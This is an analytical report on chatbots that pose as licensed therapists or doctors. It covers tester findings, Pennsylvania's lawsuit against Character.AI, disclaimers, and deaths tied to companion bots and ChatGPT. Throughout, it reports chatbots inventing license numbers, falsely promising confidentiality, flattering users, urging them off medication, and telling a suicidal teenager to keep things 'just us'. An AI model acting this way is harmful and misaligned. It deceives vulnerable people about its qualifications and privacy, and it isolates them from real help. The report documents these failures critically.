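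The company's language model writes the character's replies by predicting what text is likely to come next, given the character's description and the conversation so far. In stories, therapists usually say yes when a patient asks whether they are licensed, and they usually give a license number when asked for one. The model follows the same pattern, but it has no license, so it makes up the number.

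Kindroid, which makes a companion chatbot, gave much the same explanation to the news organization Spotlight PA (White 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). It said that a model playing a physician answers a request for a license number with "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a patient's history, and that the model cannot look anything up in the state's registry. In defending itself, Kindroid also conceded that its product will state a false credential whenever the role calls for one.

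A character can claim to be a licensed therapist even when its creator's description says it is not. The Consumer Federation made a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and specified in the description that the therapist was unlicensed. A tester then wrote that they were "glad to see you are a licensed therapist" and asked for license numbers. The character replied that it was licensed in North Carolina, gave the number 5255 and named a state social work board. The state's online register listed nobody with that number. Because the tester's message assumed the character was licensed, it is unclear whether the model was imitating a typical therapist or just agreeing with the user.

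When a Spotlight PA reporter asked a Replika character whether it was a doctor, it said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. But after he told it that it was a doctor and asked for its Pennsylvania medical license number, it gave a false one.

### What testers asked and what came back

404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, published in April 2025, describes weeks of conversations with therapist characters on AI Studio, some made by the reporter and some by other users. The reporter told one of them "I'm severely depressed" and asked whether it was a licensed therapist. It claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years of experience, and gave its license number as LP94372. It also offered to help the reporter check the number with a licensing board. Checking would have shown that the number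 was false, but the offer probably makes the claim more believable to someone who doesn't check. Most of the other therapist characters also listed credentials when pressed.

The Consumer Federation tested both platforms for its June 2025 filing. A character on Meta's platform claimed to be licensed in Washington, DC, New York and Maryland, and soon afterwards in 33 other jurisdictions. It also provided a "secure link" to verify the licenses, but the link led to a page that did not exist.

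The federation tried Character.AI's most popular mental-health character, "Therapist", whose tagline was "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment). It claimed two counseling credentials but declined to give a license number, saying falsely that its code of ethics forbade this. That answer may be worse for a user than an invented number, because the user has nothing to look up and the refusal sounds professional.

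The character "Therapist" had 46 million interactions. A "Trauma therapist" had over 800,000, and "Zoey", another supposedly licensed trauma therapist, had over 33,000. The platform had around sixty more therapy-related characters. Meta's most used therapy character had 2 million interactions. These figures don't show how many people used each character.

A second round of tests examined how such characters use the authority they claim. For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers held open-ended conversations with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. The characters regularly flattered the user and amplified negative feelings about doctors or prescription medication, and a few encouraged the user's wish to stop taking it, according to a Consumer Federation of America (2026) summary. A tester's first-person account in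 the AI Incident Database is probably of one of these conversations. The tester posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their psychiatrist and their antidepressants. Over two hours, the character came to agree with the tester, drew up a personalized plan for coming off the medication and urged the tester to follow it instead of the psychiatrist's advice. A false claim to be licensed could do real damage in such a conversation, because the user has to choose between the advice of two supposed professionals.

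The Pennsylvania Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, describes an investigator's test of Character.AI in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The investigator opened a free account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and chose one of the many results, a character named Emilie with the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether the chatbot could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

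Emilie then said it had studied at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. Asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too, had done "a stint in Philadelphia", and had license number PS306189, which is not a valid number for practicing medicine in the state. Emilie had about 45,500 interactions by April 17, 2026. These are still allegations, but the investigator verified them subject to criminal penalties for false statements.

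In June 2026, Spotlight PA ran a similar test on 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter, Jaxon White, either picked a ready-made character or wrote a description of a doctor, then listed made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. A Talkie character called "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested depression as a possible cause and gave its license number as 12345.

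In the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The Consumer Federation had found the same of ChatGPT a year earlier. These assistants also run on language models, so a company can evidently build a product that doesn't falsely claim to have a license. The federation points out that Character.AI already blocks some characters, such as Superman and Adolf Hitler, and could do the same for characters presented as licensed professionals.

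None of the testers believed the answers, so these conversations, like the tests of Tessa, don't document the therapeutic misconception. The testers also set out to ask about licenses, which many ordinary users may never do. Some of the people behind Emilie's 45,500 interactions may have wanted help, while others were probably curious or acting out a story, and "You are her patient" could open either kind of conversation. The company's chat logs might help distinguish these users, for example by showing how often they ask about credentials and then describe real symptoms.

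### The Pennsylvania lawsuit

Pennsylvania sued under a law that doesn't require it to prove what users believed. Since February 2026, a Department of State task force had been looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals (White, 2026, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*). On May 1, the department and the State Board of Medicine filed their petition in the Commonwealth Court (220 MD 2026). The petition relies on the decades-old Medical Practice Act, not on a new AI statute (Duane Morris, *No AI Law, No Problem*).

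The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practice it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or otherwise. Pennsylvania relies mainly on the last prohibition. Emilie used the title of psychiatrist and gave a license number as though the board had issued it. Character Technologies, which has no medical license, ran the system that produced both claims. On this theory, the state doesn't have to prove that Emilie diagnosed anyone or gave bad advice.

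The state doesn't have to identify an injured patient either, because the Act says that when the board asks a court to stop unlicensed practice, "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured". Licensing laws exist to keep unqualified people away from patients before anyone is hurt. The petition asks for no damages, only an order that the company cease and desist. The Act requires the court to issue an injunction if it finds that unlawful practice took place. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the governor's announcement, says that the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

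The company's role in the "holding forth" is less clear, because a user created Emilie and a language model composed its replies. Pennsylvania argues that the company practiced medicine by "allowing" the character to present itself as a doctor. Character Technologies might invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Consumer Federation argues that the law doesn't apply because creators don't write or control the replies, and its "unlicensed" character that claimed a license is good evidence for this. The argument is strong for Emilie's license number, which the model apparently made up during the conversation, but weaker for the words "Doctor of psychiatry", which the character's creator presumably wrote.

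The court may also have to decide whether a fictional doctor can hold itself out as a real one. National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) describes the issue as whether an AI character can cross from role-play into conduct that the state regulates as medicine. Unlike an actor playing a doctor on television, Emilie told one person that it was licensed in his home state, after he had described his symptoms. The company could argue, however, that both sides were role-playing. According to the petition, the investigator had created a character of his own to talk to the other characters, and Emilie's description gave the user a part to play.

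A victory for Pennsylvania would not cover every character in these tests. The Act governs medicine, so it fits a character that claims to be a psychiatrist, but psychologists and counselors generally fall under other boards and laws. Still, Jordan Cohen, a healthcare lawyer not involved in the case, told TechTarget for *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* that if the state wins, he sees no reason why others would not bring similar claims.

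### Character.AI's disclaimers

Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* summarizes the company's defense as an argument that a user who has read that a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument would help the company against a user who sued over bad advice from Emilie, but it helps less against Pennsylvania, whose claim doesn't depend on anyone's reliance. The disclaimers could still affect whether the court thinks the company presented Emilie as a doctor.

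The platform's general notice is mainly an identity disclosure. It tells users that they are talking to an AI chatbot and not a real person, that they should "treat everything it says as fiction", and that they should not rely on it for facts or advice. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, recorded this wording in 2026. The popular "Therapist" character has also carried a notice that discloses its professional status: "This is not a real person or licensed professional." That notice adds that nothing in the chat is a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment.

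A company spokesperson quoted by Futurism said that the company adds the additional language to characters whose names include "psychologist", "therapist", "doctor" or similar terms. Neither Emilie's name nor Zoey's includes such a term. If the company was still applying the rule that way in 2026, Emilie would have had only the general notice, which doesn't mention licenses. The petition doesn't mention any disclaimer, so it is unclear what the investigator saw, though the company should be able to determine this from its records.

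The placement of the notices seems to have improved. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation found that the professional notice on the "Therapist" character was in smaller type than the tagline claiming a license. The notice was visible only during the first exchanges and did not appear in emails inviting users back. In the 18 days after the federation's tester stopped using the platform, these emails promoted ten different therapist characters. The tester in the AI Incident Database later found warnings at the top and bottom of the conversation page. Spotlight PA also described Character.AI's labels as prominent, whereas some other services it tested put similar disclaimers in their terms of service, where few users are likely to look.

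A character can contradict a notice that is still on the screen. The tester in the AI Incident Database received the plan for coming off antidepressants on a page that showed both warnings. Futurism's reporters chatted with a popular "therapist" character that insisted it was licensed and had a Harvard degree. The notice is the same for everyone, while the character answers the user's question when the user has doubts. The instruction to "treat everything it says as fiction" is also too broad to be fully convincing, because much of what a chatbot says about depression is accurate. A user who notices this has some reason to discount the notice, including the part about the license.

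In a law journal, Feder calls the small disclaimers futile when the chatbot then gives advice that seems to come from a real medical professional. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA she was not convinced disclaimers get through to users. These are reasonable opinions, but neither Feder nor Kraschnewski measured what users believe after reading a disclaimer.

### Promises of confidentiality

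Neither notice covers privacy, so neither contradicts a character that promises confidentiality. When the Consumer Federation's tester asked "Therapist" about confidentiality, it replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential", except in response to a subpoena or other legal process. A human therapist might say something similar. The Meta character claimed that its conversations complied with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and that nobody else would ever see them. All five characters in the January 2026 report said the chats were confidential.

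The "therapist" chatbots' answers about privacy contradicted the companies' policies. Character.AI's policy allowed it to use messages to train models, create new products and market its services. Meta's allowed it to use the information it collected for advertising and to share it with third parties. Users could have learned this by reading the policies, but they would have had little reason to after getting a direct answer from a "therapist."

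The difference now has practical consequences because the chats are part of a bankruptcy sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character Technologies filed on October 12, 2026, and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that on December 2 the company announced it would sell the platform to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. The sale would include adult users' chat histories. The privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale.

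Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states, including Pennsylvania, and the District of Columbia oppose Character.AI's sale of users' data. The data includes chats in which users, including minors, confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters, according to a press release by California's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The states also say that the contract would not require the buyer to honor the old privacy policy or users' deletion requests after the sale. The company replies that it is not selling data to an information broker, because the buyer will keep running the platform, and that it will not transfer accounts of users under 18. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports both positions. Excluding minors depends on the company's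 age records, and the states argue that it probably misclassified many minors as adults.

Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character Technologies was still pending when *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) discussed it on August 18, 2026, and the October coverage of the company's bankruptcy mentions the suit but no ruling. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but Pennsylvania could probably proceed under an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. A sale may be the bigger obstacle. The company wants to transfer its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so an order against it might not bind the new owner.

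Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes an October 14 bankruptcy court filing in which a coalition of state attorneys general listed conditions for any buyer, including the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026. If it approves the sale without that condition, the new owner could keep such characters online while Pennsylvania's case against the old owner remains open.

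## Companion characters that users confided in: Character.AI and Chai

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024, had talked to a Character.AI character that called itself a licensed therapist. But he was in love with a different character, Daenerys, or "Dany", a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote about it in his journal and sent it his last messages. Three other people died or came to harm after confiding in companion characters: Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado; a Texas teenager identified in court papers as J.F.; and a Belgian man in his thirties. All four told chatbots things that people often tell therapists, but mostly confided in characters that acted as friends or lovers.

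### Sewell Setzer and "Dany"

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), gives one side's account, but it includes screenshots of his chats and quotes from his journal. Garcia believes he began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. He used it for ten and a half months, until the day he died.

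His parents noticed a change within weeks. By May or June he had become withdrawn and had quit the school basketball team. He slept too little, was often late for school and once fell asleep in class. When his parents took his phone, he looked for an old device or another computer to get back to the app. Late in 2023 he began spending his snack money on the $9.99 monthly subscription. Garcia blames the app for all of this. The timing fits her explanation, but it would also fit if he was becoming depressed for other reasons and used the app more as he got worse.

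Most of his conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he used names from the series, such as Aegon. Many of the exchanges were romantic or sexual, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. In his journal, he wrote that he was grateful for "not being lonely" and for his "life experiences with Daenerys", among other things. In another entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character, and that both of them would "get really depressed" when they were apart.

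He also told Dany that he was thinking about suicide. Garcia alleges that the character kept returning to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed a doubt, it replied that this was no reason to hold back. Clinicians also ask about plans, to judge how urgently they need to act, but nobody was there to act on his answer to Dany. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) said that the chatbot never told her son that it was not human or that he needed to talk to a human who could help. Such a reply would have combined an identity disclosure with a referral message when he most needed both.

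His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024, after he got in trouble at school. He found it five days later and messaged Dany shortly before he died. According to the police report that Garcia cites, he told the character that he was coming home, and it encouraged him. His message didn't mention death, so the model may have responded to it as part of the love story. The earlier exchange is stronger evidence against the company because he had explicitly mentioned suicide in it.

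Garcia's lawyers acknowledge a weakness in the chat logs. Users could apparently edit a character's replies, and some messages in her son's account are labeled "edited". Garcia cannot tell what the original wording was, though it should be in the company's records.

Garcia alleges that her son was too immature to understand Dany was not real. She supports this mainly with his age and the product's humanlike design. But he opened accounts, paid for a subscription and invented names for himself to use with characters from a television series, so he probably didn't think a woman was typing Dany's replies. His journal is better evidence of the relationship misconception, since he wrote that Dany suffered too when they were apart. Nothing Garcia quotes suggests he thought Dany was qualified to treat him or would get help for him.

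### The therapist characters in Setzer's case

The complaint also accuses Character.AI of practicing psychotherapy without a license. Garcia knows of two therapist characters her son talked to, "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely", though the second name sounds more like an offer of company than of treatment. The complaint doesn't quote any of his messages with either character or say when or how often they talked.

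The complaint includes two screenshots of a "licensed CBT therapist" with 27.4 million chats, probably the same "Therapist" that the Consumer Federation of America tested in 2025. Garcia's side took the screenshots on August 30, 2024, six months after her son's death, so they don't show what he saw. The complaint also alleges that the character offered him licensed mental health advice, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove.

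The therapist allegation deserves much less weight than the romantic one, because none of the complaint's roughly sixty paragraphs about his life and death mentions a therapist character.

Garcia's side gave the allegation more prominence in public. Tech Justice Law Project's press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, describes "the chatbot posing as a licensed therapist", encouraging suicidal thoughts and engaging in sexual conversations, as if one chatbot had done all three. Garcia's testimony also describes a single "companion" chatbot as both lover and psychotherapist. In the original complaint, these were different characters. The same lawyers' later summary of the case, Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, doesn't mention therapists.

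Still, the conversations with "Therapist" may have mattered. Garcia could recover only some of her son's chats. Character Technologies had the full records, which could show whether he described his symptoms, whether the character claimed a license and whether it referred him to anyone else. A judge allowed much of the case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before such evidence could come out at trial.

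Setzer also saw a human therapist five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, talked to his parents about social media addiction and recommended that he spend less time on social media. The therapist did not know about Character.AI. The advice was partly right, since Setzer was using his phone compulsively, but it addressed social media rather than chatbots.

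His parents didn't know about Dany either. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that when a detective called Garcia about her son's messages with AI bots, she didn't understand what he meant. Unlike the chatbot in Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's example of Jane, Dany had no connection to a therapist or anyone else who could help.

### What the notice said, and what changed

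Garcia's complaint quotes the small-type notice on Character.AI's chat screen as "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The complaint doesn't give the date the notice first appeared, but it presents the notice as the warning that users like Setzer had.

The notice doesn't mention AI, and a person writing fiction also makes everything up, so it doesn't clearly tell users that they are talking to a machine. Taken literally, it contradicts a character's claim to be a licensed therapist, but it applies equally to a character's advice to call a helpline. It would have been little help to Setzer, who loved Dany even though he surely knew that *Game of Thrones* was fiction.

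The company's marketing also gave a different impression from its notice. The app's Google Play description, quoted in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, promised characters that "hear you, understand you and remember you", which is close to what people want from someone they confide in.

Until about July 2024, the app had a 12+ rating in Apple's App Store. The company then raised it to 17+, roughly five months after Setzer's death, and changed its content filters around the same time. It introduced further protections for minors on October 22, 2024. *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), the Texas case, describes these changes and attributes the October protections to bad publicity from Garcia's lawsuit. But the court stamped her complaint as filed that same day, so the company must have prepared the protections earlier, perhaps because it knew the suit was coming.

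The company also said it had added protections for conversations about suicide. A week later, Futurism's reporters found that the suicide-prevention pop-up rarely appeared and that they could ignore it and keep talking.

By November 3, 2024, the company had replaced the notice with the general one it was still using in 2026. The new notice was an improvement because it explicitly identified the characters as AI, which the old one had only implied. According to the Texas complaint, the company changed the color from orange to white but kept the size and position. When a tester asked a character about the new wording, the character insisted that it was a real person and suggested, "Maybe it's something new they're testing."

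CBS News reported that Character.AI called Setzer's death tragic and said it took users' safety very seriously. Google said it had no part in developing Character.AI and had not used the technology it licensed from the company. In these statements, neither company disputed the messages that Garcia quoted.

### Juliana Peralta and "Hero"

Juliana Peralta died on November 8, 2023, more than three months before Setzer, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. She was an honor-roll student who loved art. She felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, a character on Character.AI, according to the lawsuit as reported in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025).

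She told the chatbot about her worries over friendships and relationships. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) quotes one reply: "I'm here to lend an ear whenever you need it." The lawsuit alleges that she said several times she planned to end her life and that the chatbot offered no resources or help. Her parents also allege that characters on the platform began sexual conversations with her.

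Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS News that when Juliana said she wanted to die, Hero "would give her a pep talk". She recalled Hero telling Juliana not to talk like that, and saying that it cared about her and would always be there. Montoya was summarizing, and she presumed that these exchanges happened daily, so the chat logs would be better evidence. If her summary is right, Hero's failure differed from Dany's. Hero discouraged suicide in roughly the words a worried friend might use, but a friend might also have told a parent or teacher. Hero's messages went only to Juliana, and Montoya said that telling it was no different from telling "the wall".

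Of the three beliefs, the belief that the chatbot had a duty of care fits this case best. The chatbot, Hero, promised to be there whenever Juliana needed it, and she kept telling it how bad things were. But this is only weak evidence that she believed it had such a duty, since she may have wanted someone to listen without telling her parents. Hero acted as a friend, and nothing in the press accounts suggests she believed it had clinical training.

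It is harder to say whether she thought Hero was a person. The Star reports that she appeared to believe she could enter the character's reality, and that her journal contained a phrase that also appeared in Setzer's. If she did believe this, she thought Hero existed somewhere as a character, not as a human at a keyboard. The old notice, if she saw it, would have been a poor correction because it told users that characters' statements were made up, not that the characters didn't exist.

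### J.F. and the psychologist character

J.F., who is autistic, downloaded Character.AI around April 2023, when he was 15. His parents had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI's rating was low enough that he could install it without asking them. In the following months he became withdrawn, had panic attacks and grew furious about limits on his screen time. He attacked his mother when she took his phone. His parents took him to a psychologist and other therapists, but nobody could work out what was wrong.

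J.F.'s mother, A.F., discovered the app in November 2023, when she found a message from him trying to persuade a younger sibling to download it. She and another Texas family sued in December 2024. Like Setzer's therapist, the professionals who saw J.F. apparently knew nothing about the chatbot.

Much of the attention went to a character that expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents, as Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) reported. The complaint also includes messages in which one character told J.F. about harming itself and another talked him out of showing his injuries to his parents. A third asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested he call a hotline first. Whether J.F. received a referral therefore depended on which character he was talking to, which his mother's lawyers reasonably treat as a sign that the platform had no standard response to self-harm.

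The complaint includes one message from a character whose profile described it as a psychologist. The character told J.F. that it was almost as if his parents had stolen his childhood, and that they had deprived him of core memories that most people have. This is better evidence than anything in Garcia's complaint about therapist characters, because it shows what the character told him. The message drew on the character's supposed expertise as a psychologist to endorse his grievance against his parents while they were trying to get him treatment. A careful psychologist who had heard only J.F.'s side would have asked more questions before suggesting this.

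But this is a single message, and the complaint doesn't establish that J.F. believed the character was a qualified psychologist. His mother doesn't have all his chats. In the ones she found, characters playing friends, admirers and a celebrity made many of the same attacks on his parents, often in harsher terms. The psychologist character may have made those attacks seem more credible, or it may have been one more character that agreed with him.

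J.F. probably knew he was using a chatbot, since he sent his sibling a screenshot of a conversation and recommended the app. But he was strongly attached to the characters, and according to his mother, he said he would return to the app at the first opportunity. Unlike Setzer and Juliana, he can still be asked what he believed about the psychologist.

Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* reports that Character.AI had recently announced it was developing a separate model for minors. Google, also a defendant, said the two companies were "completely separate".

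### The Belgian man and "Eliza"

The Belgian case came first and involved an adult using a different app, Chai. On March 28, 2023, the newspaper La Libre published an interview with the widow of a man it called Pierre. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) describes him as a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. He had grown more and more anxious about climate change for about two years, had become very religious and had withdrawn from his family. For the last six weeks of his life he talked constantly to Eliza, a Chai character that shares a name with Weizenbaum's 1960s program but is a generative chatbot. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model, although The Brussels Times' headline, *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, named ChatGPT.

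La Libre's journalists read the conversations, which Pierre had saved on his computer and phone. They found that Eliza almost always agreed with him and seemed to feed his worries. The conversations began with overpopulation and economic growth, then became romantic and religious. Eliza told him that he loved it more than his wife. In their last exchange, it asked about his suicidal thoughts but did not try to dissuade him. Because the family remained anonymous and the report doesn't give the date of his death, outsiders can check little of this. However, La Libre's *Chatbot Eliza my analysis* adds that Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert, was present at the interview.

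Pierre's widow called Eliza his "confidante", and La Libre went further, calling Eliza his real psychiatrist. That was the newspaper's judgment, and the quoted messages don't show Pierre asking for treatment or crediting Eliza with clinical training. About a year before he started using the app, he went to an emergency room at his wife's urging, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. He also consulted another psychiatrist from time to time. La Libre doesn't say whether that psychiatrist knew about Eliza before Pierre died.

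Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot and had told his wife so. Over the six weeks he treated it more and more like a person, but his most dangerous belief was about what an AI could do. He had lost hope that people would solve the climate crisis and had come to rely on technology. According to his widow, he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity. This resembles a belief that the chatbot had a duty of care, except that he expected it to look after the world rather than him.

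After the death became public, Chai co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the company had added a message offering help when users discussed unsafe subjects. Reporters at the Flemish newspaper De Standaard tried the same chatbot technology and concluded that it could encourage suicide, according to *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a post that translates their report. A message directing Pierre to human help would at least have interrupted conversations in which Eliza kept agreeing with him. La Libre's report doesn't mention what notice, if any, Chai showed him. A standard notice that Eliza was an AI would probably have done little for him, and might even have encouraged him, since he had placed his hopes in Eliza precisely because it was an AI.

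## Teenagers who came to confide in ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for help with schoolwork in September 2024. By the following March he was spending hours a day with it and telling it things he had told nobody else. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT had taken on "the role of confidant and therapist". It had not posed as a lover or claimed to have a medical license, and nobody had given it to him as a source of support.

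### From homework to daily confiding

Adam's parents found the conversations on his devices after his death, and in their complaint they describe almost month by month how his use of ChatGPT changed. At first he asked about geometry, chemical formulas, Spanish verbs, the driving rules for teenagers and what to study to become a doctor. Late in the fall he asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. When he wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing, it replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself.

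According to the complaint, ChatGPT should have suggested a mental-health professional at this point but didn't. That would have been a good idea, though a kind teacher might have given much the same answers. Because the answers were sensible, he had a reason to come back with something harder.

He also began asking ChatGPT to assess his mental health. He wanted to know whether he had "some sort of mental illness", and in March 2025 he asked, "Would you consider me suicidal". ChatGPT answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide. These questions are the clearest examples in the complaint of him treating ChatGPT as a clinician, though people also type such questions into search engines without thinking they are consulting a doctor.

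In December he had told ChatGPT that he found the possibility of suicide calming. It told him that he was not alone and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". The complaint alleges that over the next few months it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes along with crisis resources. He told it about several suicide attempts in March and April.

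The complaint puts his use in March at 3.7 hours a day and counts 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. It attributes these figures to OpenAI's own monitoring. But the lawyers wrote it before they could demand the company's internal records, so they may have run OpenAI's public moderation tool on the recovered chats themselves. In that case, the figures show what OpenAI could have detected, not what its systems flagged at the time. The complaint is also inconsistent on at least one date, placing an exchange about his parents five days before his death in one passage and one day before in another.

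### How ChatGPT described itself and his family

When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It said it had seen everything, including his darkest thoughts, and was "Still listening. Still your friend."

ChatGPT's claim to have "seen it all" presented a limitation as a qualification, since it had access only to what Adam typed. His brother had known him all his life and could have noticed that he wasn't sleeping.

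Adam tried to let his mother see an injury from one of his suicide attempts, and she said nothing. ChatGPT told him that his pain "isn't visible to the one person who should be paying attention", though it had no way of knowing what she had noticed. After he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, it told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

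A therapist also keeps conversations private, but would have broken confidentiality after hearing this from a 16-year-old. ChatGPT offered to help him think about whom he might tell, but in the same message it also offered to "keep it just here, just us".

In their last conversation, ChatGPT compared itself directly with professionals, saying it wasn't there to "throw therapy buzzwords at you" or to tell him that he mattered, like "a poster in a high school counselor's office". Taken literally, this comes close to disclosing that ChatGPT isn't a therapist or counselor, but it presented the difference as an advantage. A notice that a chatbot is not a therapist won't make a teenager more cautious if he has come to think of therapists as people who recite slogans.

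### Memory, availability and agreement

GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, had several features that could produce such a role without anyone assigning it. One was memory: a language model doesn't carry anything over between conversations by itself, so ChatGPT saves details a user shares and supplies them to the model later. OpenAI turned this on by default, and Adam left it on. According to the complaint, the saved details included his age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". He therefore didn't have to explain himself again in each conversation, as he would have had to with each new helpline volunteer.

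ChatGPT was also available at any hour. His sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and it promised him the "same voice, same stillness, always ready". A therapist sees a client for perhaps an hour a week, so the client has to rely on other people the rest of the time.

ChatGPT also showed sycophancy, which is what researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and endorse what they say. When Adam said that life was meaningless, ChatGPT told him that the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". Therapists validate feelings too, but they also question the conclusions people draw from them. ChatGPT did warn Adam after one suicide attempt that he could be in serious danger, and it suggested medical attention. But when he played down his injuries on another occasion, it dropped the subject and went back to discussing his depression.

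The Raines allege that OpenAI chose these features to keep people using the product, and that it launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week so as to get ahead of Google. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to add that the company had loosened its rules on self-harm, a change that Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* describes three stages:

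- From 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm.
- On May 8, 2024, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". It was still not to encourage self-harm.
- On February 12, 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

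The second stage matters most here, because listening and staying in the conversation is roughly what a counselor does. There's a decent case for this approach, since a flat refusal can leave someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts feeling that they have done something wrong. But a counselor can also call someone, which ChatGPT couldn't do.

The amended complaint links the third stage to a jump in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. This link is weaker because he was getting worse over the same months, whatever the cause. A change in written rules also affects a chatbot's replies only once the company has trained or instructed the model to follow them, and the complaint shows only when the wording changed.

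The original complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died. The update was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI also revised its training to "explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy".

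A later admission by OpenAI is more useful to the family. In August 2025 the company acknowledged instances, which it called rare, where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer has since described the model as "insufficiently aligned".

### What notices existed

Adam had some notice of ChatGPT's limits, mostly in documents that few teenagers read. OpenAI's terms of use set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's or guardian's permission for anyone under 18, according to El Cronista's *If you used ChatGPT before turning 18*. The terms also require users to follow separate usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to OpenAI's court filing, quoted by PC Gamer.

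| Notice | Where it appeared | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 13, and a parent's permission under 18 | Terms of use | A parent should know about the account |
| No use for "suicide" or "self-harm" | Usage policies | ChatGPT is the wrong place for these subjects |
| No reliance on output as the sole source of truth | Terms of use | Answers may be wrong |
| Referral messages | In the conversation | Other help exists |

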